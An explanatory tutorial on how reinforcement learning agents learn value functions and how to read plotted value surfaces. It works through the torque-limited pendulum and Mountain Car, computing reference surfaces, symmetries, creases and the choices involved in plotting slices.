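# Reading the learned value function of a reinforcement learning agent

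## What a value function is and how an agent learns one

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a computer program to make a sequence of decisions. The program, called the agent, acts on an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many such agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much more reward the agent will collect from a given situation. The estimate is one number per situation, so it is easy to plot. A plot over two quantities, such as position and speed, forms a surface with hills and valleys. Researchers inspect these surfaces to judge whether the agent has learned the physics or the rules of the task.

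The running example is a pendulum with a weak motor. A rigid rod hangs from a pivot, and a motor at the pivot can twist it either way. The task is to bring the rod upright and keep it there. The motor's torque is too small to lift the rod directly from the hanging position, so the agent has to swing it back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top. The agent therefore sometimes has to move the rod away from the goal, and a rod near the top may take longer to bring upright and keep there than one well below it.

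### States, rewards and returns

The state is the information that determines what can happen next. For the pendulum, it is the rod's angle and angular velocity. Both are necessary because a rod that is 30 degrees short of upright and rising fast will move differently from one that is falling at the same angle.

The observation is the input the network receives, and it can differ from the state. A common version of the pendulum task supplies the angular velocity and the cosine and sine of the angle, which together carry the same information as the state. A single still picture of the rod would omit the velocity. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives separate symbols to the hidden state of the world, the observation, and the agent's internal state, and merges them only on the assumption that the observation reveals the world's state. Tasks with that property are called Markov decision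 processes (MDPs), and the rest are partially observable MDPs. Much of the literature is less strict about these distinctions. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the letter s for "a state or observation", which is fine for a pendulum whose angle and velocity both reach the network but can mislead when the input is a picture.

The policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In general, π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. In the pendulum task, the action is a torque, and the usual reward is a penalty at every step. The penalty grows with the rod's distance from upright and its speed, and slightly with the torque.

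A reward concerns one step. The return adds up the whole future:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r_t is the reward for the action taken at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) and some other texts number the first reward t+1 instead, but the weights are the same. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. If the task does end, the final state has a value of zero because no rewards follow it.

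Discounting does a good deal to the shape of a surface. Suppose that the only reward in a task is a single 1, and that the agent walks straight to it. Each state is then worth γ raised to the number of steps still to go:

| Steps until the reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.605 | 0.951 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.366 | 0.905 |
| 200 | less than a billionth | 0.134 | 0.819 |

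With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value halves about every 7 steps away from the goal, so the surface is a narrow spike around the goal and nearly flat elsewhere. At 0.99 it halves about every 69 steps and forms a long slope. At 0.999 the whole region is a gentle plateau. The task and the agent's path are the same in all three cases. A flat area far from the goal may therefore mean only that the designer chose a low γ, and surfaces from agents with different discount factors estimate different functions.

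### Value belongs to a policy

The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the return to expect when the agent starts there and follows that policy from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

The expectation averages over the policy's random choices and any randomness in the environment. Bista's list of pitfalls begins with confusing reward with value. A pendulum's rod swinging fast through the bottom receives a large penalty at that moment, but that state can still have a relatively high value if the rod is on its way to the top.

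Two related functions deal with single actions. The action-value function Q is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between that and the value of the state:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right], \qquad A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes the advantage as the improvement in expected return from taking a in s. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action:

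$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Suppose a state has two actions, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0, and the task ends after either. If the policy picks the first action half the time, the state is worth 0.5. If it picks that action nine times in ten, the state is worth 0.9, even though the task is the same. The better action's advantage falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because the policy already takes it most of the time and there is less left to gain.

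The effect compounds in longer tasks. A standard teaching example is a five-by-five grid with γ = 0.9, in which bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. Any move from one special cell in the top row gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom row. A second special cell gives a reward of 5 and takes the agent less far. If the agent moves at random, the first special cell has a value of 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward of 10 because the agent lands beside an edge and tends to bump into it. Under the best policy, the same cell has a value of 24.4 because the agent goes straight back for another 10. The bottom left corner has a value of −1.9 under random movement and 14.4 under the best policy. Low values in the bottom row under random movement therefore don't show that it is a bad place for every agent.

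The optimal value function, V\*, is the largest value that any policy can achieve at each state:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s)$$

In a finite MDP, at least one policy achieves the optimal value V\* in every state. The environment's dynamics, the reward and γ determine V\*, but a network that estimates the value of a half-trained policy should differ from it. A dip in a plot of the network's estimates may therefore correctly show where the policy makes mistakes.

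### The Bellman equation

A return is the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking expectations of both sides gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

For the optimal value function, the best action replaces the average over the policy's actions:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma V^{*}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

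Both hold in the grid. The cell that gives a reward of 10 sends the agent to a cell that has a value of −1.3 under the random policy and 16.0 under the best one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first cell's value is 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) ≈ 8.8 under the random policy and 10 + 0.9 × 16.0 = 24.4 under the best one.

The equation relates a state's value to the values of the states that can follow it, but it doesn't directly relate the values of states that are merely close together on a plot. For example, two pendulum states with nearly the same angle and velocity can have quite different values if one has just enough energy to reach the top and the other must swing back first.

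### Two ways to train a critic

When a task has few states and its rules are known, one can solve the Bellman equation as a system with one equation per state. When the states are continuous or the rules are unknown, agents usually estimate the value function with a neural network called the critic. Its output for state s is V_w(s), where w is the network's weights. Training moves the output at visited states towards a target, and the two basic methods use different targets.

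Monte Carlo regression waits until the episode (one run of the task from start to end) is over, works out the return that actually followed each visited state, and uses that as the target:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left[\,G_t - V_w(s_t)\,\right]\nabla_w V_w(s_t)$$

The gradient at the end is the direction in weight space that raises the output at this state, and α is a small step size. The return from one run may be far from the average, but the errors cancel over many runs under a fixed policy.

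Temporal-difference (TD) learning waits a single step. Its target is the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left[\,r_t + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1}) - V_w(s_t)\,\right]\nabla_w V_w(s_t)$$

The quantity in brackets is the TD error. The update treats the target as a constant, although it too depends on w.

The Monte Carlo and TD rules can push the same estimate in opposite directions. Suppose the critic outputs 0.40 at the current state and 0.60 at the next, the reward between them is 0, and γ is 0.99. The TD target is 0.594, so the TD update raises the estimate for the current state. If the run ends with a return of 0, the Monte Carlo target is 0, so the Monte Carlo update lowers that estimate. Both updates are reasonable, because the Monte Carlo rule uses the outcome of this run, while the TD rule uses what the critic learned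 about the next state from earlier experience.

With limited data, the methods can also give different answers. In an example with eight recorded episodes and no discounting, one episode starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. Both methods estimate the value of B as 6/8, or 0.75. For A, Monte Carlo regression gives 0, because the only return that followed A was 0. TD learning, repeated over the same data until its estimates stop changing, gives 0.75, because A led to B. If B is a full state, meaning that its future does not depend on how the agent got there, the TD answer is probably more accurate. If the observation labelled B hides something that differs after A, the Monte Carlo answer may be more accurate.

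TD learning is practical because it can proceed during an episode or in a task that never ends. However, the target for the current state includes the estimate for the next state, so an error in one estimate can spread to others. Compromises are common. One can add up n actual rewards before using the critic's estimate, or blend targets of many lengths, as in TD(λ), which Murphy treats as a combination of the two approaches. With a network, any of these updates also changes the output at other states, including states the agent has never visited.

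### Where the value function sits in the agent

In Q-learning, the value function is also the decision rule. The agent learns an estimate of Q for every action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. For a table of values the update is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\right]$$

and a network version adjusts weights in the same way as above. There is no separate estimate of V to plot, but the maximum of Q over the actions takes its place.

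That maximum is an estimate of the optimal value, which may exceed what the agent earns while it is still exploring. In another textbook grid, the shortest path to the goal runs along a cliff edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. An agent that uses Q-learning and moves at random one time in ten learns the values of the path along the edge, and its random moves sometimes take it over the cliff. Sarsa is a variant that replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Its values account for the random moves, so the agent comes to prefer a longer path away from the edge. Both sets of values can be correct because they describe different policies.

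In actor-critic methods, one network, the actor, holds the policy, and a critic estimates that policy's value function. The most familiar of these methods is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Bista covers in the same part of the book as policy gradients and actor-critic learning. A PPO agent plays for a while with its current policy. The training program then uses the critic to estimate an advantage for each action taken. The simplest estimate is the TD error, which on average equals the advantage if the critic is exact. The program makes actions with a positive estimate more likely and actions with a negative estimate less likely, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move the policy far in one update. The program also updates the critic, often towards a blended target of the kind just described, and then repeats the cycle.

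The critic thus affects the policy only through training. When the trained agent runs, the actor alone picks the actions, so deleting the critic would not change them. In many implementations the two share their early layers but have separate outputs. A plot of a PPO critic therefore shows the estimates that the training program used to grade actions, while a plot of a Q-learning agent's values shows the estimates the agent uses to choose them.

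### Value surfaces and loss landscapes

A value surface is the critic's output plotted over two or more state variables. Drawing one for the pendulum means laying a grid over angle and angular velocity, converting each grid point into the observation the network expects, running the critic on it, and plotting the result as a height or a colour. These two variables fully describe the pendulum's state, so the plot omits no state variables. For a task with more variables, the plot shows a slice in which all but two stay at fixed values.

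Plots of a similar look can show something quite different. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control*, draw a surface with hills and valleys for a critic, but its horizontal axes are directions in the space of the network's weights. They trained controllers for a cart-pole (a pole hinged to a moving cart) and for a spacecraft's attitude, and saved the critic's weights at the end of every episode. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions along which data vary most, then supplied two directions δ and η. The height at each point of the grid is

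$$f(x, y) = L(\theta^{*} + x\,\delta + y\,\eta)$$

where θ\* is a chosen centre point in weight space and L is the mismatch between the critic's outputs and a set of TD targets. By default the states come from the final episode and the targets from the final policy, and both stay fixed across the grid.

Each point on that landscape is a complete critic with its own value surface. A low point means that a critic with those weights fits the targets well, and a wide basin means that small changes to the weights worsen the fit only slightly. Liu and colleagues use such features to compare stable with unstable training, but they acknowledge that the fixed targets do not reproduce the actual training objective, which moved as the policy changed. The landscape does not show whether the critic rates a fast-rising pole above a falling one. Liu and colleagues also mention a third kind of plot, the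 reward surface, which shows how the total reward varies with the policy's parameters.

Their critic estimates a cost, which the actor learns to keep small. This convention is common in control engineering, and it makes the desirable states the low points of the value surface. Before reading any such plot, it helps to check what the axes are and whether high or low values are better.

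## Working out what the surface should look like

Even when the axes and the sign are clear, a viewer needs something to compare a value surface with. Without a comparison, they could find a plausible explanation for almost any smooth surface, including one from a critic that has learned very little. They might take a peak at the upright position as a sign that the critic has learned the goal, a slope towards it as a sign of progress, and a flat region as a sign that the goal is far away.

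Suppose a pendulum critic has learned only to output a scaled copy of the immediate penalty for angle and speed. Its plot is a neat dome that peaks where the rod is upright and at rest. A rod 45 degrees from upright and moving at 2.96 radians per second gets the same penalty whether it is rising or falling, so the dome has the same height in both cases. The optimal values of these two states differ by roughly 100 when γ = 0.99, as the calculation below shows. Someone who wrote down that difference before plotting can tell the dome from the optimal value function, which they probably couldn't do just by checking for a sensible-looking hill.

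### The equations and limits of the pendulum

Gymnasium is a widely used library of test tasks for reinforcement learning. Its documentation page for this task, Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, gives the reward at each step as

$$r = -\left(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\omega^2 + 0.001\,u^2\right)$$

where θ is the angle from upright in radians, between −π and π, ω is the angular velocity and u is the torque. The torque stays between −2 and 2, the speed between −8 and 8, and gravity g is 10. The default code sets the mass m and length l to 1 and advances time in steps of 0.05 seconds. The equation of motion, which also appears in tutorial code that PyTorch publishes for a pendulum with the same cost, is

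$$\ddot\theta = \frac{3g}{2l}\sin\theta + \frac{3}{ml^2}\,u = 15\sin\theta + 3u$$

The threes come from treating the pendulum as a uniform rod rather than as a weight on a string.

The reward is always between −16.27 and 0, so with γ = 0.99 every value on the plot should lie between −1,627 and 0. A rod that hangs at rest forever has a value of −π²/(1 − γ), or −987. The optimal surface should be well above −987 at the hanging position, and it should reach 0 where the rod is upright and at rest.

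Full torque contributes an acceleration of 6, and gravity contributes 15 sin θ. The two balance when sin θ = 0.4, which is 23.6 degrees from upright. The motor can push a resting rod straight up only if the rod is closer than that. Otherwise, the agent has to let it fall and build up speed.

### Which states can reach the top in the current swing

With no torque and no friction, the quantity ½ω² + 15 cos θ stays constant. It equals 15 for a rod that is upright and at rest, so a free pendulum just reaches the top when

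$$\omega^2 = 30\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

This requires 7.75 rad/s at the bottom and 5.48 at the horizontal. The curve is a useful guide, but the motor can still help or brake the rod on the way up. Full torque in the direction of motion adds 6 to ½ω² for every radian travelled, and full torque against it removes the same amount. The hardest point for a slow rod is 23.6 degrees short of upright, because after that the motor is stronger than gravity. A fast rod may overshoot by up to 23.6 degrees and still come back. Working through the energy gives three speeds for each angle:

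| Angle from upright | Slowest rod that full torque can push up | Free pendulum | Fastest rod that full braking can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° (hanging) | 4.97 rad/s | 7.75 rad/s | above the speed limit |
| 135° | 5.04 | 7.16 | above the speed limit |
| 90° | 3.69 | 5.48 | 7.16 |
| 45° | 1.34 | 2.96 | 4.54 |
| 23.6° | 0 | 1.58 | 3.14 |

All of these are speeds towards the top, so θ and ω have opposite signs. On a plot with angle on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis, they form two bands, one running from the upper left to the centre and the other from the lower right to the centre. The surface should be high inside each band. It should drop sharply at speeds just below the band, because the rod falls back and needs another swing. It should also drop at speeds just above the band, because the rod goes over the top and has to come round again.

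Heights along the free curve can be estimated from the penalties a coasting rod collects. A rod that coasts up from the bottom collects about 63 in penalties before it settles at the top, compared with about 16 from the horizontal and about 4 from 45 degrees. The optimal value without discounting should be roughly the negative of these numbers or somewhat better, since the agent can also use the motor. A rod at 45 degrees with the same speed in the other direction is falling too fast for the motor to stop. Coasting round to 45 degrees on the far side takes about 17 steps and adds about 118 in penalties, which is the source of the predicted gap of about 100.

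The same arithmetic predicts how the agent swings the rod up from rest at the bottom. Full torque in one direction lifts the rod 49 degrees. Full torque in the other direction then takes it through the bottom at 4.52 rad/s, just short of the required 4.97, so it turns back 122 degrees from hanging. The next swing has more than enough energy. The rod therefore has to turn back twice, and the optimal surface should give the hanging state a value that includes both swings.

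These figures assume continuous time. At 7.75 rad/s the rod turns 22 degrees in one simulator step, so the edges in Gymnasium will be slightly off these curves and the heights may differ by several points.

### Symmetry and wrap-around

Reflecting the pendulum in a vertical mirror changes the sign of the angle, the velocity and the torque, and leaves the reward alone. The optimal value function therefore satisfies

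$$V^*(\theta, \omega) = V^*(-\theta, -\omega)$$

On the plot, this means a half turn about the centre leaves the surface unchanged. Flipping only the velocity should change it a lot, because that turns a rising rod into a falling one. Neither operation changes the dome from the start of this section, so passing the half-turn test is weak evidence on its own.

The left and right edges of the plot must also match, because −180 and +180 degrees are the same position. Combined with the symmetry, this means a hanging rod has the same value whether it moves clockwise or anticlockwise at 4 rad/s.

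The symmetry is a firm prediction for V\*, but it holds for Vπ only if the policy is symmetric, so a trained critic may break it without making any error. *Value Iteration in Continuous Actions, States and Time* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021) compared policies for a torque-limited pendulum. The paper's method, which uses the equations of motion, learned to swing up from both sides, and its value function had a sharp ridge leading to the top. The deep reinforcement learning baselines usually favored swinging up from one side.

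### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

As the steps become shorter, the Bellman equation turns into an equation about the slopes of the surface, called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation. Lee and Sutton (2017), in *Integral Policy Iterations for Reinforcement Learning Problems in Continuous Time and Space*, give a general form with discounting. For the pendulum, with Δt for the length of a step, it becomes

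$$-\frac{\ln\gamma}{\Delta t}\,V = \max_{|u|\le 2}\left[\frac{r}{\Delta t} + \omega\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta} + (15\sin\theta + 3u)\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial\omega}\right]$$

The last two terms add up to the rate at which the value changes as the pendulum moves. The slope along the angle axis is multiplied by the rate at which the angle changes, and the slope along the velocity axis by the acceleration. Under the best torque, the reward plus the rate at which the value rises must equal a small multiple of the value. Without discounting, that multiple is zero, so the value must rise exactly as fast as the agent incurs penalties.

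Take the rod at the horizontal, rising at 5.48 rad/s. Its penalty is about 5.5 per step, so the value should be about 5.5 higher one step later. With no torque, that step changes the angle by about −0.27 radians and the velocity by about +0.75. The equation therefore requires

$$-0.27\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta} + 0.75\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial\omega} \approx 5.5$$

This is one condition on two slopes. It fixes how steep the surface is along the rod's motion but not across it, so the equation can hold on both sides of a cliff. (The slope along the velocity axis also determines the best torque, which matters when one tries to recover a policy from the surface.)

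### Where the surface has creases

The HJB equation assumes that the surface has slopes, and Lee and Sutton's theory also assumes that the slopes vary continuously. But Han and Yang (2023) proved in *On the Nonsmooth Geometry and Neural Approximation of the Optimal Value Function* that a pendulum's optimal value function has no continuous slope where the pendulum hangs at rest.

Suppose the surface is smooth at the state where the rod hangs at rest. The torque enters the cost as a square, so the HJB equation has exactly one best torque. By symmetry, swinging up to the left costs the same as swinging up to the right, so if u is best then −u is best as well, and the best torque must be zero. But with zero torque the rod stays at rest, and the two sides of the HJB equation differ by the cost of hanging. The surface therefore cannot be smooth at that state.

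Han and Yang's problem has no discounting, but a version of the argument still works with it. If the surface were smooth at the hanging position, its value there would have to equal the value of hanging there forever, which is −987 for γ = 0.99. An agent can easily do better, for example by holding the torque at 2, which moves the rod away from the worst angle and adds only a small penalty for speed. So the crease should appear on the Gymnasium surface too.

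A crease forms where two options have equal value. The surface follows the larger of the two values, and a different option is better on each side of the crease, so the surface folds upwards like the floor of a valley. In plots of cost, such as Han and Yang's, the same crease looks like a ridge.

Away from the hanging position, the evidence for creases is numerical. Han and Yang started from a small region around upright, where a standard quadratic formula gives the value, and integrated the conditions for an optimal path backwards in time. With a torque limit, this took 78,797 paths and about 371 million value samples. They looked for points where two paths to different copies of the upright position (such as 0 and 360 degrees) had the same cost. These points form spirals when the angle is plotted without wrapping at 360 degrees. Between the spirals, the computed surface satisfied the HJB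 equation with an average error of about 0.0001. The error was much larger close to the spirals, so the computed surface is most reliable away from the creases.

With a torque limit, their surface also seems to have a jump, which runs along the path of a rod under full torque and passes very close to the point where full torque balances gravity. In the Gymnasium pendulum, this is the slow edge of the band in the table above. Han and Yang could neither prove nor disprove that the jump is real, and the apparent jump remained when they added a discount factor. This may not matter much to someone reading a plot, because a jump and a very steep slope look the same on any practical grid.

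The numbers in their study do not transfer directly to Gymnasium's pendulum. Their pendulum has some friction and is a point mass, so a torque limit of 2 balances gravity only within about 11.8 degrees of upright. Their cost also gives speed ten times as much weight, relative to the squared angle near the top, as Gymnasium's does.

Han and Yang then fitted neural networks to the surface, using two hidden layers of 200 units and taking the sine and cosine of the angle and the angular velocity as inputs. With as few as 50 samples of the optimal value, a network produced a controller that swung the pendulum up from everywhere they tried. The training also used the quadratic formula near the top, a penalty for violating the HJB equation, and a penalty for steep slopes. A second method used no optimal values. It took 100,000 points from the raw backward paths, many of which are not optimal, and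 penalized the network more for exceeding a path's cost than for going below it. This pushes the network towards the lowest path cost at each state, and the resulting controller also worked from everywhere they tried.

Han and Yang judged the networks mainly by the controllers they produced. A network can round off a crease and still give a good controller, because when two options are nearly equally good, either is a fine choice. A smooth critic at the hanging position is therefore weak evidence that training has failed. However, the smooth degree-seven polynomial that Han and Yang plotted for comparison hardly captured the creased geometry at all.

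### Computing a reference surface on a grid

The predictions so far give edges, symmetries and rough heights. Value iteration can compute the full surface by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly on a grid. For the pendulum it works as follows.

1. Choose a grid, for example 101 angles by 101 velocities, and set every value to zero. Join the two ends of the angle axis.
2. Choose a set of torques, for example 21 values from −2 to 2.
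3. From each grid point, apply each torque for one step using the simulator's own update, and record the reward and the next state.
4. The next state usually falls between grid points, so estimate its value by interpolating between the points around it.
5. Replace the value at the grid point with the largest result of r + γV(next state) over the torques.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the values stop changing.

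Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. For γ = 0.99, the initial error is at most 1,627, so 965 sweeps are enough to bring it below 0.1. With 10,201 states and 21 torques, this takes about 207 million updates, which an ordinary computer can do easily. For γ = 0.9, 71 sweeps are enough. Without discounting, this guarantee doesn't hold, and Han and Yang say it is unclear whether the method converges on their problem.

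The sweeps converge to the exact solution of the grid problem, which differs slightly from the pendulum problem. Interpolation in effect replaces the next state with a random choice among nearby grid points, weighted by how close they are. Ong (2015) writes it in this form in *Value Function Approximation via Low Rank Models*. Near an edge, some of those grid points lie on the wrong side, so the grid solution blurs the drop. Munos and Moore proved that, for one family of interpolation schemes, the solution approaches the optimal continuous-time value as the grid becomes finer. It makes sense to double the resolution and see where the surface changes. If it changes by 20 near the slow edge and by 0.5 elsewhere, a critic that differs from the grid solution by 10 near that edge isn't clearly wrong.

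The main limitation is the number of variables. With 101 points per variable and four bytes per value, the sizes are:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (pendulum) | 10,201 | 41 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 4 megabytes |
| 4 (cart-pole with its position) | 104 million | 416 megabytes |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 4.2 terabytes |

Computing time is proportional to the number of torques, which grows exponentially with the number of motors. In ordinary interpolation, the number of points used doubles with each variable, reaching 64 in six dimensions. Munos and Moore's scheme uses triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, which need only one point more than the number of variables, or seven in six dimensions.

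A variable-resolution grid extends the method by starting with large cells and splitting only some of them, such as those where the value or the best action changes sharply, or those that affect the values of many other states. For the pendulum, this would concentrate the points along the edges of the bands. Lutter and colleagues replace the grid with a neural network fitted to value-iteration targets at sampled states, and they compute the best torque with a formula instead of trying each one. Fitting a network can undo the shrinking of the error, so convergence is no longer guaranteed. A surface from such a method is useful for comparison, but I would hesitate to call it a reference without further checks.

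### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is another standard task with two state variables. A car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right, but its engine is too weak to climb directly. Ong, who takes the definition from Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the update for velocity v and position x as

$$v \leftarrow v + 0.001\,a - 0.0025\cos(3x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

where the throttle a is between −1 and 1. The position runs from −1.2 to 0.6, the velocity from −0.07 to 0.07, and the goal is at x = 0.5. The reward is −1 per step before the goal and 10 at the goal.

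Mountain Car's physics is nearly the same as the pendulum's. If we define an angle φ = 3x + π/2, which is zero at the bottom of the valley, its acceleration is −0.0075 sin φ + 0.003a. The pendulum's acceleration is −15 sin φ + 3u, where φ is its angle from hanging straight down. In both tasks, the strongest push is 0.4 times the strongest pull of gravity, so the two equations differ only in the unit of time. The car's goal is 4 degrees short of the angle at which the pendulum is upright.

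The pendulum's thresholds therefore apply to the car too. At the bottom of the valley, the car needs a velocity of about 0.058 to coast to the goal, or about 0.037 to get there at full throttle. If it is moving slightly slower than 0.037, it has to roll back and try again. A full swing near the valley floor takes about 73 steps, so falling short should add several tens of steps.

With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the value is minus the number of steps remaining, apart from the constant 10 at the end. Textbook plots often show the cost-to-go instead, which turns the surface upside down. Ong solved the task by value iteration on a grid of 50 positions by 50 velocities, with 1,000 throttle settings. The resulting policy took an average of 54.5 steps from a random start, which indicates the rough scale of the surface's heights.

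The surface differs from the pendulum's because of the goal, the reward and the left wall. Only one hill has a goal, so the half-turn symmetry disappears. The car may reach the goal at any speed, so the surface has no edge at high speed beyond which the car overshoots. If the car stops dead when it hits the left wall, as in the usual version, states just before impact should have almost the same value whatever the car's speed.

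### Changing the physics, the reward and the discount factor

Comparing the two tasks changes several things at once. On a grid, one can change them one at a time and solve again. This shows which features of the pendulum's surface come from the physics:

| Change | Speed needed to coast up from the bottom | Angle where full torque balances gravity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75 rad/s | 23.6° |
| Gravity from 10 to 5 | 5.48 | 53.1° |
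| Mass doubled | 7.75 | 11.5° |
| Speed penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 | 7.75 | 23.6° |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.9 | 7.75 | 23.6° |

Changing gravity changes both numbers. Mass cancels out of the free motion, so doubling it does not change the free curve but narrows the band around it. If a critic trained with double the mass has a band of the same width, it has probably not learned the effect of the motor. The reward and the discount factor do not move these thresholds, although both can change how sharply the thresholds appear on the surface.

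The reward determines the heights of the surface and where in the band it is highest. Close to upright, the penalty on speed pulls the crest towards slower speeds than the free curve, and a larger penalty pulls it further, so a crest slightly off the free curve doesn't mean the physics is wrong. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every value by 10. Adding 10 to every reward adds 1,000 to every value when γ = 0.99, which raises the whole surface without changing its shape. The shift is uniform because the pendulum task has no natural end. In Mountain Car, which does end, adding 1 to the reward of −1 per step would remove the penalty for delay, and without discounting the surface would become flat.

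Lee and Sutton's pendulum has a reward based on 100 cos θ, which is positive near the top and negative near the bottom, so the peak of their surface is well above zero. The peak for Gymnasium's pendulum is at zero. You therefore can't tell from the sign of a value alone whether it predicts success.

The discount factor determines how much future penalties affect a state's value. A small free swing about the hanging position takes about 32 steps of the Gymnasium simulator. A penalty one full swing away keeps 72% of its weight with γ = 0.99, but only 3% with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the surface therefore mostly reflects the penalties of the next half swing, and far from the top it should look more like the dome.

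Discounting has an even stronger effect on Mountain Car's boundary. Counting only the −1 per step, the values of a state 54 steps from the goal and one 90 steps away differ by 36 without discounting, by about 18 with γ = 0.99, and by 0.03 with γ = 0.9. The car needs the same momentum in each case, but with γ = 0.9 the boundary would be invisible on an ordinary colour scale.

Discount factors from different papers also need converting to the same time step before comparing the surfaces. Lee and Sutton apply their γ = 0.1 per second, so it is less short-sighted than it looks. Over one 0.05-second step of the Gymnasium pendulum, it corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.89.

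## Drawing the surface: which variables, which slice, which states

Drawing the pendulum critic's surface takes only a few lines of code. The task has two state variables, and the reference surface already uses a grid over both. Most tasks have more variables, and their plots depend on choices that the axes do not reveal. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose two state variables for the axes.
2. Decide what values the remaining variables take.
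3. Convert each grid point into the kind of observation the network received in training.
4. Run the critic on every grid point.
5. Mark the parts of the grid that the agent has visited.
6. Choose the colour scale.

### Choosing the two variables

The best pair of variables to plot is usually one whose pattern you can already predict. For the pendulum, the equations of motion predict two bands over angle and angular velocity. A cart-pole has four state variables, so there are six possible pairs. The pole's angle and angular velocity show whether the critic distinguishes a falling pole from a recovering one. The cart's position and velocity show whether the value estimates drop as the cart heads for the end of its track.

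It also helps if the two variables interact, meaning that the effect of one on the value depends on the other. Take an invented value function of a position x and a velocity v, both between −1 and 1:

$$V(x, v) = 1 - |x + 0.5v|$$

Over x and v, this is a straight ridge of height 1 along the line x = −0.5v. Starting from x = 0 and v = 0, changing only x to −0.5 lowers the value by 0.5, and so does changing only v to 1. Making both changes leaves the value at 1. Without a prediction, one can run the same check on the critic for each pair of variables and plot the pairs whose joint effect differs most from the sum of their separate effects.

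### What to do with the other variables

The simplest treatment is to fix the other variables at constants, which gives a slice. A second is to average the critic's output over states the agent visited. A third is to take recorded states, change only the two plotted variables in each, and keep the results separate. The differences already appear when the invented function is plotted against x alone, so that v is the variable left over:

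| Treatment of v | Shape of the plot against x | Highest point |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at v = 0 | Tent | 1, at x = 0 |
| Fixed at v = 1 | Tent | 1, at x = −0.5 |
| Averaged over all v from −1 to 1 | Rounded hump, 0.75 − x² in the middle | 0.75, at x = 0 |
| Averaged over the v that occurred at each x, if the agent always had v = −2x | Flat line between −0.5 and 0.5 | 1, everywhere on the line |
| One curve per recorded state | Many tents | 1, at x = −0.5v for each state |

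Both slices are correct, but someone who saw only the first might conclude that x = 0 is always the best position. Slices keep ridges and edges sharp, and they are easy to compare with a reference surface that uses the same constants. However, setting each fixed variable to its average can produce a state that never occurs. If an agent passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, its average position may be inside the obstacle. Copying the constants from a recorded state ensures that the fixed values occurred together, and plotting several slices side by side shows whether a feature moves when the constants change.

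Averaging over all velocities hides that the value can reach 1 at every position between −0.5 and 0.5. Where the average peaks also depends on the data. For this function, the peak is at −0.5 times the median velocity, so data from an agent that mostly moves right puts the peak left of zero, even though the critic is the same.

Averaging only over velocities that occurred at each position causes a different problem. An agent that stays on the ridge has a value of 1 wherever it is, so the plot is flat and position seems not to matter. The first average includes combinations of x and v that may never have occurred, while the second mixes the effect of x with that of the velocity that came with it. If the caption is only "averaged over v", the reader can't tell which average the plot shows.

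Changing variables inside recorded states avoids averaging. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this with Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools, and has to eat and drink. They ran a trained PPO agent for 10,000 episodes and took at most one state from each, five steps before the agent drank and with water in view. In each of the resulting 9,473 states, they set health to 2 or 9 and the agent's internal water level to 0 or 9, leaving the terrain, creatures and inventory as recorded. This gave a two-by-two surface for each state, which they drew once with the visible water present and once with grass in its place.

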